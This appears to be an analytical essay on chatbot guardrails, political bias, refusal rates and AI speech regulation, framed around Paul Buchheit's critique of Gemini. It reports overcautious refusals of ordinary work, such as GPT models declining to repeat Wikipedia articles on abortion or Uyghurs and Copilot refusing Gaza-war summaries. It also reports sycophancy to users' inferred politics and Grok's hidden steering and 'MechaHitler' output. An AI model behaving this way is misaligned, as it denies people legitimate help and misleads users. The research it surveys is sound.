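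This argument for guardrails is hard to reconcile with the one about injury. When Garcia sued, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had said. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she let most of the case go ahead. If the company's argument had succeeded, parents would have found it much harder to sue over a chatbot's words. A defender of guardrails who wants companies to be held responsible for such harm can't also claim full First Amendment protection for everything a chatbot produces.

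Buchheit can accept most of this, because he isn't asking for a law to control Gemini. Courts have also shown some sympathy for his worry that governments push companies to restrict speech. Mucher and colleagues cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law that made businesses assess whether their content might harm children. The court objected that the law "deputized" them as censors for the state. Courts are more tolerant when a law only requires companies to disclose facts about how a system works. They might therefore uphold a disclosure rule for prompt rewriting but not a rule about the pictures. Such disclosure would tell users about the part of Gemini's behaviour they were least able to detect.

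### Casey Newton's middle position

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, accepted the reasons for guardrails but wanted fewer of them. In the week of the Gemini pause, he defended prompt rewriting in principle because a chatbot with users worldwide often doesn't know who is asking or what sort of person they expect to see, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one will suit. But he called it an obvious factual error to depict German soldiers of the 1930s with no white men among them.

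Newton thought chatbots were generally too censorious, at least for adults. ChatGPT had once refused to show him a picture it had made of a teddy bear, and chatbots avoided many questions about basic sexual health. He argued that nobody blames Photoshop when someone uses it to make an offensive picture, and that companies should be frank about their models' biases and trust people more. Buchheit makes much the same point with his comparison to the car designer. But Buchheit sees open models as an escape from control, while Newton warned that frustrated users would turn to something worse, such as the right-wing platform Gab, whose new chatbots included some with instructions to deny the Holocaust. Newton saw this risk as a reason for the big companies to loosen their restrictions a little.

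The companies' published rules have since moved some way towards Newton's position. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, the document it uses to train Claude's character and judgement, treats unhelpfulness as a drawback and never as automatically safe. It warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and against lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice. Claude is supposed to judge a doubtful request by imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most requests pass this test easily, but a few are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

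Nobody would reject the mitochondria question under that test. But the classifiers that flagged it are separate from Claude and use their own rules, so a model can have sensible instructions about refusals while the filter in front of it doesn't apply them.

On contested political questions, the constitution says Claude should be fair to people across the spectrum, use neutral terms, and generally keep its opinions to itself. Claude should make the best case for most positions when asked, but it should also state clear facts plainly, even when they are unwelcome. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, has had similar rules since a revision in February 2025. It says the models should not steer users towards an agenda and should describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly. It also says no topic is inherently off limits, though it separately restricts dangerous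 content.

A model that followed either document would have discussed the lab leak in 2021. But both documents let the company decide which questions are contested, and Facebook changed its decision about the lab leak in an afternoon.

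## What the evidence says about bias, refusals and regulation

Researchers can test much of what Buchheit and the defenders of guardrails disagree about, and since 2025 they have begun to.

### Do chatbots lean politically?

If Google's office culture explains Gemini's pictures, a chatbot should share the politics of the company that built it. If the training text is to blame, most chatbots should lean the same way, whoever built them. If Buchheit is right to blame frightened managers, models should avoid the opinions that cause their makers the most trouble. Grok is a useful test of all three explanations because Elon Musk's company xAI promoted it as the opposite of a "woke" chatbot. Buchheit praised Musk's aim of making it "maximally truth seeking".

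In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let ordinary users decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. The participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Many Democrats agreed, so Republican resentment can't explain the result. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral, little more than a year after the controversy over Gemini's images. Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem more balanced.

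In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked newer models the same study's questions for The Washington Post and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

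But Schaul limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, relaxed the conditions step by step. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
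| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One fringe question was whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, and "yes" is not the usual conservative answer. The replication kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

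Counting one-sided answers misses answers that describe both sides and then pick one. When newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored the answers from the last row, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's lean was mild. So the slant is real, but the Post's test probably exaggerated how much of it people see in ordinary use.

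Bias looks smaller still in the companies' own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another OpenAI model then scored the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. That figure is so low partly because most people aren't asking about politics, so a user who does ask can infer very little from it about the answer they will get.

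Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models give equal help to opposing sides. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual instructions, which ask for political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without theirs, so the comparison may favor Claude slightly.

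A model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on Schaul's if it writes equally good essays for both parties on request but favours one of them when someone asks a plain question. The plain question matters more for Buchheit's argument, because a person who asks for a Republican essay already knows what they want to say.

A chatbot's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the request began "As a conservative Republican". It rose only to between 85% and 93% with "As a progressive Democrat", apparently because the models already answered as if the questioner leaned left. When asked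 to predict which answer an unidentified questioner wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

This looks more like flattery than censorship. It's hard to say a model imposes an ideology when one short phrase reverses its political lean, though someone who never mentions their politics still gets the left-leaning default.

Grok gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model in Schaul's test, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab's staff presumably didn't want that. These two results are the best evidence that a company's politics are not the main cause of the slant.

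The LessWrong replication suggests several other causes, including training that favours expert sources and text from countries where American liberal positions are ordinary. It also suggests that companies train hardest against bigotry, because it does the most damage to their reputations, and that this training makes models cautious about ordinary conservative views too. This is close to Buchheit's theory of fear, but the replication doesn't test it.

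Gemini's results show that a company can remove most one-sided answers if it wants to, so a company that leaves the slant in place is choosing to, even if it never meant to create that slant. But balance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error.

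Grok has a poor record of "truth seeking". In February 2025, users found that it had a hidden instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after new instructions had encouraged politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users also found the next version, Grok 4, searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

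All this happened after Buchheit's interviews, but his argument is most convincing against this kind of hidden steering. The steering happened at a company owned by the man he credited with rescuing free speech.

A company could find out where the slant comes from by releasing the same model at each stage of its training and having judges from both parties compare the answers without knowing which stage they came from. If the slant were there before anyone trained the model to be safe and polite, it would have come from the original text, whereas if it appeared afterwards, the company would have introduced it.

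### Do models refuse too much?

Buchheit's account of Google's launch checklist suggests that restrictions pile up. The companies say that better models can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, so needless refusals should become rarer.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to track refusals over time. They chose 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of social issues and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles about them. Every two weeks the system sends each article to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to China's DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me", and records whether the model does so. DeepSeek also gets the articles in Chinese. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because its articles give a model few good reasons to refuse.

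In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 only 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks. Article length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those cases, both models refused a little over 1% of the articles. GPT-5 also gave more answers that seemed to comply but didn't repeat the text, and Dai and colleagues left these out of the refusal rate. But length was sometimes a doubtful reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, calling it very long and "sensitive", though it had repeated more than 380 longer articles.

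Much of the rest looks like clumsy caution. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4% of the articles, mostly for violence. It flagged a biographical article about Joe Biden's family because the article described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. GPT-4.1 refused articles related to Biden more often than those related to any other American politician, including Trump, which doesn't suggest an effort to protect Democrats.

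Some changes were more suspicious. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion, just as Texas legislators were passing a bill that let people sue distributors of abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Each topic had only about ten articles, so a few refusals could change the percentage a lot, but the abortion refusals weren't random. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the article "History of abortion" another 100 times, it refused every time, but it never refused the comparison article, "Skilled worker".

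GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts. If OpenAI had changed a rule, it was apparently steering the model away from the whole subject instead of taking a side. That fits Buchheit's prediction about nervous lawyers, although the only evidence of a link with Texas is the timing.

Deliberate censorship looks different. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on subjects that China censors, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Its responses were also more consistent, changing over repeated rounds on only three articles in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1.

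AI Watchman measures whether a model will repeat a text, which many people never ask it to do. GPT-5 refused to repeat the article on ethnic stereotypes but offered a summary. Anthropic's test used more natural requests, such as writing an essay for one side of a political dispute. Grok 4 refused almost none of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Llama 4 refused 9%. By 2026 the loudest complaints were about refusals on biology and computer security, as with Claude Fable 5, rather than political opinions.

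Individual refusals can still matter. For *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report about the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and refused again when she tried later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave her summaries. She worries about people whose employer or country allows only Copilot. For them, the refusal would work much like a ban.

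The evidence lacks a consistent yearly measure of how often models refuse harmless requests in real conversations. OpenAI has already checked a sample of real ChatGPT traffic for political bias, so it could do the same for refusals. If the refusal rate on political subjects kept falling even as companies faced more lawsuits, Buchheit's prediction would be wrong.

### Do rules about harm become rules about opinion?

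Buchheit expects laws about harm to lead companies to censor opinions to avoid liability. Supporters of AI safety laws think legislators can prevent this by defining harm narrowly enough. California's SB 1047, which Buchheit attacked in August 2024, was an attempt at such a definition.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, so very few startups would have come near those thresholds. Developers had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care that it didn't cause or help cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and comparably serious harm. The bill didn't mention offensive speech or misinformation. It also excluded harm from information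 that people could reasonably find elsewhere, so a chatbot that discussed the lab leak theory wouldn't have violated it.

Buchheit and Garry Tan's comparison with a jailed car designer overstates the bill, since no version would have jailed an engineer over a customer's crime. Under the version before the legislature when they spoke, developers could have faced perjury charges for lying to the state about safety, but legislators removed that provision later in August. The state's attorney general could still bring a civil case, seeking damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeated violation.

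The comparison is fairer on another point, because a developer could have been liable for what a stranger did with its model, even after the stranger had downloaded and cheaply altered a copy. This was a real problem for open-weight models, since developers can't supervise those copies. But carmakers also have to pay when a careless design contributes to an accident, and "reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard that falls well short of the "unlimited liability" Buchheit described.

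Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, although a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a high-risk setting. The veto meant that Buchheit's prediction that company lawyers would respond with "draconian guardrails" was never tested. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

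The clearest attempts to influence what American chatbots say about politics have come from Republicans. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites an unnamed model, plainly Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". At the signing Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

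The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists such ideas as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model explained the evidence for unconscious bias, one official could decide it was seeking the truth and another that it was breaking the neutrality rule.

But the order covers only government purchases, so companies can sell what they like to everyone else. They can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions and other documents. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order, repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also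 ask for the model's hidden instructions and what its filters block. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the guidance bans no particular model. Agencies are allowed to apply it to image generators, which could expose prompt rewriting like Gemini's.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since drafted a standard AI contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it, such as its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that the agency issued the clause around the start of October 2026, and Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports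 that the Pentagon had issued its own guidance by 23 October. A company may find it cheaper to train one model that suits the government than to maintain two, and a purchasing rule would then also change what the public gets.

There is little sign of that so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted substantially as politics in Washington changed. GPT-5.5 still leaned left in Schaul's test almost a year after Trump signed the order.

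In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with action for deceptive business practices because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal documents about how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he didn't write to xAI, although Grok had just been praising Hitler. Bailey had also been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of similarly pressuring tech companies over speech.

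Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies would have a strong legal case if they resisted. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. One of the scholars, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, warned that legal protection might not matter if companies preferred to appease politicians. None of the companies that received Bailey's letters publicly defended its right to let a chatbot criticise the president.

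Bailey's inquiry is the best evidence for Buchheit's prediction, because Bailey used a law against deceiving customers to go after an opinion. Buchheit's examples of the lab leak and the Babylon Bee both involve progressives silencing their critics, which gives the impression that censorship comes from the left. The inquiry weakens that impression, because Bailey is a Republican official who acted on behalf of a Republican president.

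Courts have sometimes stopped this kind of pressure. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully when it tried to punish and ban Anthropic (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The dispute began over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude, so it was more about a company's right to keep its guardrails than about anyone's right to avoid them.

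Buchheit's argument depends on laws about physical danger leading companies to suppress political opinions, but none of these cases shows that happening. An audit like AI Watchman could test for this by comparing a model's political answers before and after such a law took effect. If the answers changed, the company's internal messages would still have to show that its lawyers had asked for the change.
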